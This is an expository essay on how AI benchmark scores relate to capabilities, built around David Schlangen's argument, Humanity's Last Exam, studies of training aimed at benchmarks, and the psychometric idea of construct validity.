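# Theoretical Commitments in AI Evaluation: Measuring Progress Without a Clear Model of the Target Capability

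## What a benchmark is and what its score is said to show

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether a new method beats an old one, and companies publish the scores when they release a product. In most of these uses, people take the score to show more than performance on the test itself. A system that scores 90% on a reading test has answered 90% of the items correctly, but the people who report the figure usually mean that the system can read.

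David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, examined that step from items to ability in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) and again in the shorter *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. He doubts that a better score is progress unless someone can say what the progress is towards. The two papers supply most of the vocabulary a reader needs.

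### Tasks, datasets and scores

One example task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a relation linguists call entailment. Most readers would agree that "Someone is indoors" follows from "A woman is slicing bread in her kitchen." They would say that "The woman is hungry" does not, since people slice bread for other reasons too.

Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs that fits a description of the task, where the inputs, the outputs or both contain natural language. In the example, the inputs are pairs of sentences and the outputs are the labels "follows" and "does not follow". In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Schlangen writes a task as a tuple $(S, A, \mathcal{L}, D_T)$, where $S$ is the set of possible inputs, $A$ is the set of possible outputs, $\mathcal{L}: S \to A$ is the function that gives each input its output, and $D_T$ is the description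 the function must fit. Translation is a language task with language on both sides, while describing a picture has language only in the output.

$D_T$ is usually an ordinary phrase, so it is less exact than the notation makes it look. For example, "Say whether B follows from A" uses the word "follows" without defining it. Schlangen calls this an intensional description, one that picks out the task by a concept. An extensional description instead lists example pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, in which each $y$ is the right output for its $x$. Such a list is a dataset, and each pair is an item.

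Neither description can replace the other. Examples alone do not fix the task, because the number of possible sentence pairs is unlimited and any finite list of them is compatible with many different mappings. The verbal description produces no data until somebody turns it into an instruction for annotators. In Schlangen's sample instruction for entailment, annotators judge whether B could normally also describe a situation that A describes well. The word "normally" affects the labels. A logician who reads "follows" strictly might object that some kitchens are outdoors and give the bread example the opposite label.

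Verifying a dataset means checking that its answers are right, given the description in words. Standard methods include having several people label the same item and measuring how often they agree. These methods work only if each item has a definite answer, and Schlangen cites a 2019 finding by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski that annotators can disagree about entailment without any of them making a mistake.

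Validating a dataset means arguing that its items represent the task. Schlangen imagines a collection of only giraffe pictures, each with an accurate sentence describing it. Every item would pass verification, but the collection would be a poor sample of the task of describing images, though it might be a good one for describing images of giraffes. The same thing could happen with entailment if, in every pair, B were just A with an adjective missing. All the labels could be correct, but a perfect score would show only that a system can handle missing adjectives. Validation is less formal than verification because no statistic computed on the giraffe pictures alone would reveal that other animals are absent.

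A benchmark is a task together with a dataset and a metric, which people use to compare systems. The metric, or scoring rule, turns a system's outputs into a number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. For example, a system that correctly labels whether one sentence entails another in 870 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 87%. If half the pairs are entailments, flipping a coin would give about 50% accuracy, and the 87% means little without that comparison.

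A capability is an ability that people credit to a system beyond the items in the test. When Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman introduced a large entailment dataset in 2018, they wrote that a model must handle phenomena including quantification (words such as "all" and "some"), tense, belief and coreference (working out that "she" and "the woman" refer to the same person). A reader of novels or contracts needs these abilities too. The 87% score covers only the thousand pairs, and extending it to anything else requires a further argument. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity.

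### What makes a task worth doing

Schlangen calls tasks that people want done for their own sake, such as translation and search, product tasks. A better translation system is useful whether or not anyone can name the ability behind it. An annotation task produces something of interest to linguists, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, and linguistic theory specifies the correct output.

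A benchmark task, in Schlangen's narrow sense of the term, has value only as a test. Hardly anybody needs a system that judges whether people slicing bread are indoors. The task is worth setting if it tests a particular ability and nothing else, and if it separates systems that have more of that ability from those that have less. If it turns out to be unconnected to that ability, it has very little value, whereas a translation system would still be useful for translating.

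The labels describe reasons for caring about a task, so one task can have more than one label. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark that tests whether a proposed change to a program is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Maintainers of such projects care about that directly, so they can learn something from the 49.1% that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2, even if they have no view on what programming ability consists of. An entailment score is of no use to a reader who has no view on what the underlying ability consists of.

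### From training for the test to general-purpose models

The word "benchmark" came to language research from computing, where engineers give a known workload to a machine built for other work and measure how well it performs. Around 2019, language researchers were instead training a model on one part of a dataset and testing it on the rest, so the model had no use outside the benchmark. Schlangen compares this with a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the tests to raise its results, a practice that most people would think undermines the tests. Under these conditions, a score could show only how well a given learning algorithm picks up a capability from a given dataset, not how far a system possesses that capability.

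Machine-learning researchers had long compared algorithms in this way, on datasets for tasks that ranged from classifying flowers to classifying credit records, and they assumed no connection between these tasks. In Schlangen's view, language datasets differ because they all sample one phenomenon, language use. Success on one should therefore have some bearing on the others, but Schlangen found little systematic study of whether it did.

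The practice has since changed a good deal, and *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* (Antoine, 2026) traces the stages. Researchers used to choose a task, annotate data for it, often design the model's architecture around it, and pick a suitable metric. Models such as BERT then learned to predict hidden words in large amounts of text before being trained further, or fine-tuned, on each task. In 2020, T5 recast every task as text in and text out, and GPT-3 could take on a task from a written instruction and a few examples, without fine-tuning. Later training on conversations and human feedback made this the usual way to use a language model.

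The result is the general-purpose model, which developers train once on broad data and then test on many benchmarks without separate training for each. According to Antoine, researchers now organise their work around the model rather than the task. The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 is typical. The two are the same underlying model with different sets of safeguards. Franzen counts 15 score lines in Anthropic's comparison, on subjects including programming, business automation, computer security and protein design.

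In one respect this brings AI testing closer to the testing of people. The system exists before the test and has other uses, so it again makes sense to ask whether it has a capability. In 2019 the task description guided the annotators, and the model received only their examples; now the model receives the description as its instructions. Schlangen had contrasted people, who can pick up a new task from a description and a few examples, with models that needed massive amounts of data for each task. That contrast has largely disappeared for tasks that fit into a written prompt.

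Scores have also become harder to interpret. Older benchmarks included a training set, so everyone knew which examples a model had learned the task from. Developers of general-purpose models train them on enormous amounts of text that they seldom publish, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether that text included the test items or close copies of them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, have risen a long way in less than two years. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI organised the benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, supplied the questions. The public set contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small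 bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, according to recent research on its medieval pronunciation. A third asks for which class of graphs a particular random process settles into a uniform distribution. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the model gives one answer to each question, a language model checks it against the reference answer, and the score is the percentage correct.

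In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's o3-mini, which could not process images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two figures come from different conditions. Fable 5.2 had tools, while Phan and colleagues describe a set-up in which the model only reasons and answers. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces part of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic also blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had a second model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sources. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much, they account for about eight points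 of the 66-point rise.

The starting score is also odd because of how the questions were chosen. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. Because o1 was one of the models in this check, its 8% mostly measures how often it correctly answered questions it had already failed once. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute the remaining correct answers to noise. o1 would probably have done better on equally hard questions that had not been selected this way, and the rise since then would look smaller.

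The top of the scale is also in some doubt, because reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. A later audit of 200 sampled questions led to an estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers in the public set. Some of these answers are probably wrong, though disagreement alone does not prove it, and a system that gives the correct answer instead loses the mark. A perfect expert might therefore score well below 100%.

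Even after all these deductions, most of the rise remains. Recent models answer many questions that every model in the original check got wrong, but it is hard to say what ability this reflects. Phan and colleagues call the exam a focused measure of "technical knowledge and reasoning", which are two different things. Researchers who use the exam in their own experiments describe it in other ways. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) says it tests the upper limits of general reasoning and knowledge, with no outside tools allowed, and *SCOPE* (2025) says the questions test "genuine understanding" as opposed to pattern matching or memorisation. These descriptions differ on how a web search affects the test. If the exam measures what a model knows, looking up a fact about hummingbird anatomy bypasses the question, but if it measures the ability to answer expert questions correctly by any means, the search is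 part of that ability.

Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. Results from late 2026 support that caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of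 a prompt.

Neither study has a comparable result from early 2025, so neither can show that workplace skill or reliability failed to improve along with the exam score. But their results make it hard to describe the improvement as a gain in expertise in the everyday sense, because an expert who can answer questions at the edge of a discipline can normally also count mugs. The 74.2% could have come from more stored knowledge, better reasoning, more skilful searching or some mixture of these, and the score alone does not show which.

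## Schlangen's argument, premise by premise

Researchers can describe Humanity's Last Exam in such different ways because benchmark designers rarely write out the step from a score to an ability. Schlangen wrote it out in 2019. He found one informal argument behind the reasons researchers gave for introducing new language tasks, and asked when that argument works. His 2021 paper keeps the core of this analysis almost word for word and adds an account of what a trained model can show.

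### The argument behind a new benchmark

The argument has five premises:

1. To do a task $T$ well, an agent must have a set of capabilities, $C_T$.
2. Competent language users have these capabilities and draw on them when they use language. If $C_L$ is the set of all the capabilities of such a user, then $C_T \subseteq C_L$.
3. The dataset $D$ represents $T$.
4. A model that scores well on $D$ has modelled $T$, and with it the capabilities in $C_T$.
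5. What the model has learned about these capabilities carries over to other tasks that need them.

The conclusion is that a better score on $D$ is progress towards a model of competent language use.

Schlangen gives the first two premises and the conclusion in one passage, and the other premises come from his discussion of what the argument requires. For entailment, $C_T$ might include working out who "she" refers to and what a speaker commits to by saying "all". A model that labels most sentence pairs correctly would then have modelled those abilities to some degree. Readers of novels need them too, so a model with a higher entailment score should be closer to being able to follow a novel.

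Schlangen supports his claim that researchers reason this way with a few quotations, which he says he picked more or less at random. One comes from the 2015 paper in which Stanislaw Antol and colleagues introduced visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. They list abilities with a sample question for each, such as object detection for counting bikes and reasoning from knowledge for deciding whether a pizza is vegetarian. They also suggest that the task is "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving all of artificial intelligence. Schlangen reads this as close to a claim that $C_T$ and $C_L$ are the same set.

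Another of his quotations supports a different argument. Cleo Condoravdi and colleagues wrote in 2003 that recognising entailment is a necessary but not sufficient criterion for understanding language. If they are right, a system that fails at entailment does not understand language, but a system that succeeds might not understand it either, so a low score is much more informative than a high one. The benchmark argument depends on the converse, that a system cannot recognise entailments without the capabilities in question. A researcher could accept either claim and reject the other, and the common remark that entailment is "central" to understanding is consistent with both.

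Schlangen also remarks that seemingly every other paper introduces a task and a dataset, which he says is not quite true but not far off. In a footnote, he reports a search of the long and short papers from the 2018 ACL and EMNLP conferences, two of the main venues for language research. The search returned 94 hits for "introduce new dataset", 20 for "introduce new corpus" and 101 for "introduce new task". He does not give the total number of papers, and one paper could produce several hits, so the share of papers that introduced a task or dataset is unknown. The practice was clearly common, but the count does not show how many of these papers gave a proper argument for their task.

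### People, models and the capabilities a task needs

The first premise is about an "agent", which could be a person or a machine, but it is more plausible for people. A person asked whether the elephant in a photograph is asleep will look at the photograph. Schlangen imagines a picture dataset in which the true statements are exactly the ones that mention giraffes. A model could get every item right by searching for giraffe words, without using the pictures. He points out that people might still need the capability to do the task, because they would probably not notice the pattern. Evidence about how people solve a task therefore supports the premise for people, but it is weak evidence about how a high-scoring model solved it.

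A result like this is evidence of a fault in the dataset, but not necessarily in the task. Someone could collect new statements without the giraffe pattern, and solving the task might then require the pictures. To reject the task itself, a critic would have to argue that any reasonable dataset for it would have the same fault.

On the fourth premise, Schlangen separates what a good score establishes from what it only suggests. If a model $M$ trained on one part of $D$ does well on the rest, then learning algorithms of this type can model $D$, and $D$ contains enough information to do the task as $D$ presents it. Any claim about $T$ depends on how well $D$ represents $T$. Researchers can test this by collecting a second dataset, $D'$, using the same task description but different instructions for annotators. At a minimum, the same algorithm should be able to learn $D'$ when trained on it.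 Stronger evidence would be the model trained on $D$ also doing well on $D'$ without further training.

A typical research paper compares two models. If $M'$ is $M$ with one design change, and $M'$ scores higher, the change may well be the cause. Schlangen allows that researchers can then take the change as leading to a more adequate model of $C_T$. This inference depends on the earlier premises. On the giraffe dataset, a change that made a model better at spotting giraffe words would raise the score without bringing the model closer to answering questions about pictures.

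### Why naming a capability takes theory

The claim that task $T$ needs the ability to do $T$ is always true, so it is uninformative. The claim that $T$ needs the ability to compute a sentence's syntactic structure, meaning how its words group into phrases, is more informative because it could be false. Schlangen proposes ranking arguments for benchmarks by how precisely they specify the capability a task needs. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim is worth more the more it rules out.

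An experiment could refute the syntactic claim. A researcher could shuffle the words in every sentence, which destroys most of the syntactic structure, and test a model on the result. If the model did just as well as before, it would not need syntax for this dataset. No such experiment could refute the claim that the task needs the ability to do the task. The claim that it needs language understanding is almost as hard to refute, because its defenders can usually decide afterwards what counts as understanding.

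According to Schlangen, a claim that could be false must refer to constructs from a theory of cognitive capabilities. "Syntactic structure" is a term from linguistics, and anyone who uses it commits to some of what linguists say about it. The same goes for terms from psychology, such as "working memory". In the slides for his 2021 conference talk, Schlangen observes that the justifications in papers introducing benchmarks use theoretical language from psychology and linguistics without the theory.

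His requirement is probably too strict, because a claim can be testable without being theoretical. "You need the picture to answer these questions" uses no theory of vision or language, but it could be false, and it was false, or largely so, for the first big visual question-answering dataset. Schlangen allows for such claims elsewhere, when he says that researchers may have "theoretical or pre-theoretical" reasons for regarding some information as essential. Theory becomes hard to avoid when the claim is about what a system does with the information, for example whether it works out the structure of a sentence or only notes which words occur in it.

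In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues (2023) adopted the notation $C_T$ and examined which capabilities benchmark designers include in the set. For eight language tasks, they read the papers behind the most common benchmarks. The stated capabilities for each task overlapped but often varied between benchmarks. For example, the designers of two summarisation benchmarks, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, all claimed to test language understanding. XSum's designers also listed generating novel language and handling various domains, while CNN/Daily Mail's designers listed knowledge from outside the benchmark. Two researchers who report progress on summarisation may therefore have different abilities in mind, because the task's name does not determine what $C_T$ contains.

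In a survey by the same group, 46 practitioners rated how clearly and consistently people in the field define each task, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings for entailment ranged from 2 to 6. Entailment and judging whether a text is positive or negative in tone seemed the least clear, while translation and coreference scored higher. The survey recorded impressions, mostly from academics, so it cannot show how far people's definitions differ. Still, the ratings suggest that Schlangen took too much for granted. He had noted that annotators can disagree about single items, but he argued as if everyone understands the task itself in the same way.

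Subramonian and colleagues also disagree with Schlangen about where $C_T$ comes from. A researcher can start with a capability that seems linguistically interesting and invent a task that needs it, or start with an application and ask what its users need a system to do. If the task comes from an application, its value does not depend on the second premise. A company that wants summaries of insurance claims has a reason to test for knowledge of insurance, whether or not that knowledge is part of an ordinary speaker's competence.

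### Separability, exhaustivity and transferability

Schlangen distinguishes two assumptions about how a named capability relates to the rest of language competence. Separability, in its strongest form, is the claim that the capabilities in $C_T$ are fully separate from all the others, $C_L \setminus C_T$. Researchers could then build the best possible solution for $C_T$ without any risk of making it unsuitable for the rest of language. Exhaustivity, in its strongest form, is the claim that $T$ brings out every aspect of a capability $c$. A model of $c$ built only for $T$ would then also work for any other task $T'$, so far as $T'$ needs $c$.

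Pronoun resolution, the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, shows how separability and exhaustivity could fail. In "The nurse handed the girl a glass of water because she was thirsty", a reader can tell that "she" is the girl by knowing why people hand each other water. If cases like this are common, pronoun resolution is not separable from everyday knowledge, and a model built for pronouns alone will eventually have to be rebuilt. Exhaustivity would fail for a dataset in which every pronoun refers to somebody in the previous sentence. A model could handle all of these and still fail on a novel, where "he" may be a man last mentioned two pages earlier, or in conversation, where "she" may be a woman across the room. Such a model has pronoun resolution only as required by $T$, which Schlangen regards as the weakest claim one can make for a task.

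In 2021 Schlangen used "separability" in a different sense. He asked whether "$c$ as required by $T$" is separable from other tasks involving $c$, or whether it is all there is to know about $c$. If pronoun resolution in the dataset were separable in this sense, progress on it would have no bearing on pronouns elsewhere, which would count against the benchmark. Separability in the 2019 sense helps researchers, because it lets them work on one part of competence at a time. The 2019 sense is more useful for asking whether competence divides into parts, and exhaustivity already covers the 2021 question.

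The hope that parts can be built separately and joined later is much older than benchmarks. Schlangen quotes a 1972 report by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who planned to develop a collection of "micro-worlds", small artificial domains for a program to reason about, and eventually "knit them together". He thinks research in simulated environments makes the same kind of assumption about the world that benchmark research makes about language, and may be open to the old criticisms of micro-worlds.

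The third assumption, transferability, appeared only in 2021. It is a property of models, whereas the other two assumptions concern tasks and capabilities. A model has it if what the model learned about $c$ on one task can help on other tasks that involve $c$. Schlangen stresses that the model must have learned this "and not just the modeller". A researcher who builds a pronoun resolver may learn which designs work and use that knowledge in the next project, even if the resolver is useless outside its dataset. This is a kind of progress, but not the kind described in the fifth premise.

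A task could exhaust a capability even if a particular model of the task doesn't transfer. For example, a dataset might cover every use of pronouns in English, but a model might still have memorised the answers. Schlangen thinks that benchmark research has to assume transferability because researchers treat the benchmark as something to model as well as a measuring tool. He offers no evidence in either paper that capabilities are separable or that models transfer, and in 2021 he wrote that there was no theory of whether language competence divides into capabilities that can be learned one at a time.

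### Three ways of making progress

How much theory a claim of progress needs depends on what has improved. According to Schlangen, the claim that a model is better needs the least argument, because it rests on a higher score on the same dataset and metric. Even here he has reservations, since the higher-scoring model may have used far more computing power or more training data. The value of a better model also depends on the value of the task.

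No metric can rank two datasets in this way, because each dataset has its own items. Anyone who proposes a better dataset has to argue that it represents the task more faithfully, usually by appealing to capabilities. For example, soon after Antol and colleagues published their visual question answering dataset, other researchers found that models without access to the pictures were competitive on it. By 2017 there was a new version with less of this bias. The correction required only the everyday idea that one should look at a picture to answer a question about it.

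Jacob Andreas and colleagues went further in 2016 with a second complaint, that most of the questions were too simple because answering them took only one or two pieces of information from the picture. They wanted to test compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a complex expression from its parts and how they combine. Their dataset, SHAPES, paired artificial images with machine-made sentences about the relative positions of objects. These images depict the world much less well than photographs do. They are an improvement only for someone who accepts that compositionality is part of the task and that photographs with simple questions do not test it. Later researchers built more artificial datasets, and in 2018 one group returned to photographs but kept the more complex sentences.

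Showing that a new task is better than an old one takes the most argument. The two tasks may share no items, metric or description, so they can only be compared by the capabilities they require. Schlangen writes that the case for a new task $T'$ should ideally mention how $C_{T'}$ relates to $C_T$. For example, the new set of capabilities might contain the old one, or it might cover a part of competence that no earlier task covered. Either claim assumes a view of how $C_L$ divides into parts. The case for a better dataset could often rest on a single capability and a reason to think that the old data missed it.

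Schlangen also mentions research that looks for capabilities inside a trained model. In 2019, for example, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning examined whether a language model's internal representations contained something like the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences. Schlangen guesses at the reasoning behind such studies, since he finds it is seldom stated. He suggests that finding the trees would show that linguists were right to postulate them, while not finding them would show that a model can do the task without them, to the extent that it succeeds. The second inference is less secure than it sounds, because the model could contain the trees in a form the search was not designed to detect.

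In 2021, Schlangen proposed arranging tasks into a curriculum, ordered by complexity and by which tasks include others, and measuring a model's development along it. This would force researchers to state how tasks relate. He did not work out the details, and deciding which tasks include others would itself require the account of competence that he found missing.

### How strong the claim is

In 2019 Schlangen wrote that it "seems difficult to properly motivate a task" without assumptions about how $C_L$ decomposes, and he added that these may be implicit. His claim is about the reasons for choosing a task, and a researcher with a sensible but unstated view of language competence would satisfy it. He did not write that progress is impossible to measure without such assumptions. In the 2021 version, he similarly says that a benchmark's link to a capability seems difficult to specify without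 terms from theories of the domain. A researcher can borrow a theory's terms without believing all of it, and Schlangen recommends renewed contact with linguistics and psychology "if only to disagree explicitly". In the slides, he even invites "a principled argument for why we needn't care".

Part of this weak claim is true by definition, since a benchmark task in Schlangen's narrow sense has value only as a test, and whoever defends one has to name the ability it tests. He adds that the name will have to come from a theory, and that using it commits the researcher to some view of how the ability relates to other abilities. An opponent could respond by justifying a benchmark in another way, for instance by showing that its scores predict something people care about.

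Others have made stronger claims. Jo and Wilson (2025) write in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability "already presupposes a theory" of what being capable at a task means. This extends the point from choosing tasks to interpreting scores, but the theory could still be implicit and right. The strongest claim is in *Theory Trace Card*, where Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) discuss tests of social abilities such as empathy. They hold that a missing theory "renders measurement claims groundless" and that explicitness is a "necessary condition for progress" in evaluating these abilities.

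Different evidence would refute the strong and weak claims. It would take only one clear case of people measuring an ability well, and improving it, before anyone had spelled out what it consisted of to refute a general version of the strong claim. That case wouldn't refute Schlangen's weaker claim, because those people may have had good implicit assumptions, and he says only that doing without any assumptions is hard. The weak claim is therefore much harder to refute, but it gives less reason to distrust a benchmark whose designers never stated a theory.

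### What general-purpose models change

Schlangen had left researchers only the question of how well an algorithm learns a capability $c$ from $D$. With general-purpose models, they can also ask again whether a system has $c$. But the premises about what the task needs and whether the dataset represents it are as open to doubt as before; a dataset full of giraffes, for example, is a poor test of any system, however its developers trained it.

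The premise about transfer changes more. It concerned what a model learns from $D$, but a general-purpose model may have learned nothing from $D$. The premise now has to be that a model's high score on $T$ predicts a high score on $T'$, which is a claim about how abilities correlate. The conclusion changes too. Few developers of commercial systems set out to model the competence of a human speaker, so "progress towards modelling language competence" no longer describes most of these developers' goals.

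Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, addresses this loss of an obvious target. Researchers have described large language models as models of language, of human language use, of reasoning and of intelligence in general, and he looks for a description that commits him to as little as possible. He treats a prompt as a way of finding a function inside the model. The prompt contains a task description, worked examples or both. When these stay fixed and only the item $x$ varies, the model's answers define a function $\hat{f}$. The person who wrote the prompt intended some function $f^*$, such as translating English into French. A test set measures how closely $\hat{f}$ approximates $f^*$.

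On this account, a score applies to a model and a prompt together. If a small change in the prompt's wording leads to a different $\hat{f}$ and a much lower score, it is unclear whether the model lacks the capability or the prompt failed to elicit it. This problem hardly arose in 2019, when researchers fixed the function by training the model on examples.

Schlangen is cautious about what a good approximation shows. He asks whether doing well on multiple-choice questions about anatomy is evidence that a model understands the questions, or the medical knowledge in them. The model might interpolate between similar examples in the training data or generalise beyond them. He also imagines a model that does equally well on mathematics questions for ten-year-olds and on those for seventeen-year-olds, which most pupils find much harder. Such a model may be using a different mechanism from pupils,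 in which case it is doubtful that the test shows the same thing about both. His later work addresses what would show understanding.

General-purpose models also remove a comparison that Schlangen had found useful. When researchers added the same pre-trained component to separate models for many tasks, performance might improve on some tasks and not others. Schlangen suggested that the tasks that improved must have something in common, though describing it would require theoretical terms. A single model that does every task from a prompt has no version without the component to compare it with, so researchers have to look for shared abilities in other ways.

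### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers of general-purpose models know which benchmarks people will use, and many prepare for them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, since it need not involve copying test items into the training data. Developers may add question-and-answer material to the pre-training text, or choose the mixture of texts that leads to better benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes scores harder to compare.

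To measure the effect, they tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computing power that went into its pre-training, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, $\alpha$ is the rate at which they rise after that, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on similar tasks, and the lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

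A second experiment helps explain the lead on MMLU. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks with four possible answers per question, are usually scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the four options in the prompt and had the models pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models had a large lead. The questions were the same, so the newer models had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format. In Schlangen's notation, the set $C_T$ for MMLU includes skill at choosing from a list of options, which hardly anyone means by "knowledge".

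The result for GSM8K is more ambiguous because the further training consisted of about 600,000 mathematics examples, and a model might well learn some mathematics from those. The older models caught up, which shows that they could reach the same level with the same preparation, but not that they had the ability all along.

Giving every model the same preparation thus brings back the question that Schlangen thought benchmarks could answer, which is how well an algorithm learns $c$ from $D$. The pre-trained model now takes the place of the algorithm. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, acknowledge that they measure a model's "potential". They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first training the models on each benchmark's own training set. With this training, the agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's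 $\tau$ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks put two models in the same order roughly 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it.

More consistent rankings are useful to someone who plans to adapt a model for a special purpose. Someone who wants to use the model as it is needs to know what it can do now, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still the right way to find out. None of their models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

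Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a way to familiarise a model with a test while teaching it very little. They train it on a single question with a known answer, so that it picks up the format. Then they let it practise on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and reward it for agreeing with the answer it gives most often. They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. Before the practice, those versions led the original by 27 percentage points on average. Afterwards the lead had almost vanished. The exceptions included a version trained on the output of a stronger model. Practising on half of one benchmark's questions also raised scores almost as much on the other half, so the gains did not come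 only from fitting particular questions.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their evidence is stronger than the GSM8K result because the models received no new information about mathematics apart from one answer. But rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can raise its accuracy on a question from 60% to nearly 100%. Whether the original model could already reason as well as the further-trained versions therefore depends on whether reliability is part of reasoning. Someone who thinks it is will say that further training gave those versions a real ability, and that practice gave the original model the same ability.

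## What kind of thing a capability is

Can a model that gets a question right on 60% of its attempts reason as well as one that always does? The answer depends on what kind of thing an ability is, which no benchmark score can settle. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1920s, because they also use tests to draw conclusions about things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its designers say it measures. AI researchers have taken most of their answers from this debate, and philosophers have added another from their work on abilities.

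### Whatever the test measures

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept means no more than the operations scientists use to measure it, a view philosophers call operationalism. The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim in 1923, writing that intelligence is what the tests test, although he meant this as a starting point for research.

Under operationalism, a benchmark designer only has to fix the procedure exactly, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The resulting number is then the capability by definition, so nobody can object that the test measures the wrong thing.

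The drawback is that the number has no bearing on anything outside the procedure. On a strict reading, any change to the procedure creates a new concept, so Humanity's Last Exam with and without web search would measure two separate capabilities. Most scientists also mean more by their terms than a procedure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of hunger, which an experimenter could define as the time since an animal last ate. An experimenter interested in the body's need for food would reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used in the meantime.

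Some psychologists at the time defended a more modest version, in which researchers list what a test predicts and treat two tests as interchangeable if they predict the same things. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this works only when the two tests correlate almost perfectly. They add that people who use tests often need predictions about situations that nobody has studied. A counsellor may know that a test predicts sweating before an exam, but a client's problem is likely to be something else, and the counsellor then needs some idea of what the test measures. Similarly, a company that wants to use a model for a new kind of work needs some idea of what the model's evaluations measure.

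### A place in a network of relations

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl thought that scientists explain what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking set of such laws a nomological network. The laws may be only statistical. Some connect constructs with each other, but a network can be tested only if at least some of its laws connect a construct with observable behaviour.

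Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by students who know the person, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class, career aims or values, which would be surprising if it measured ambition.

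Psychologists later named these two kinds of result. Correlations with tests of related constructs are convergent evidence, and the absence of correlations with tests of unrelated constructs is discriminant evidence. Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect, but in this example it rules out ambition.

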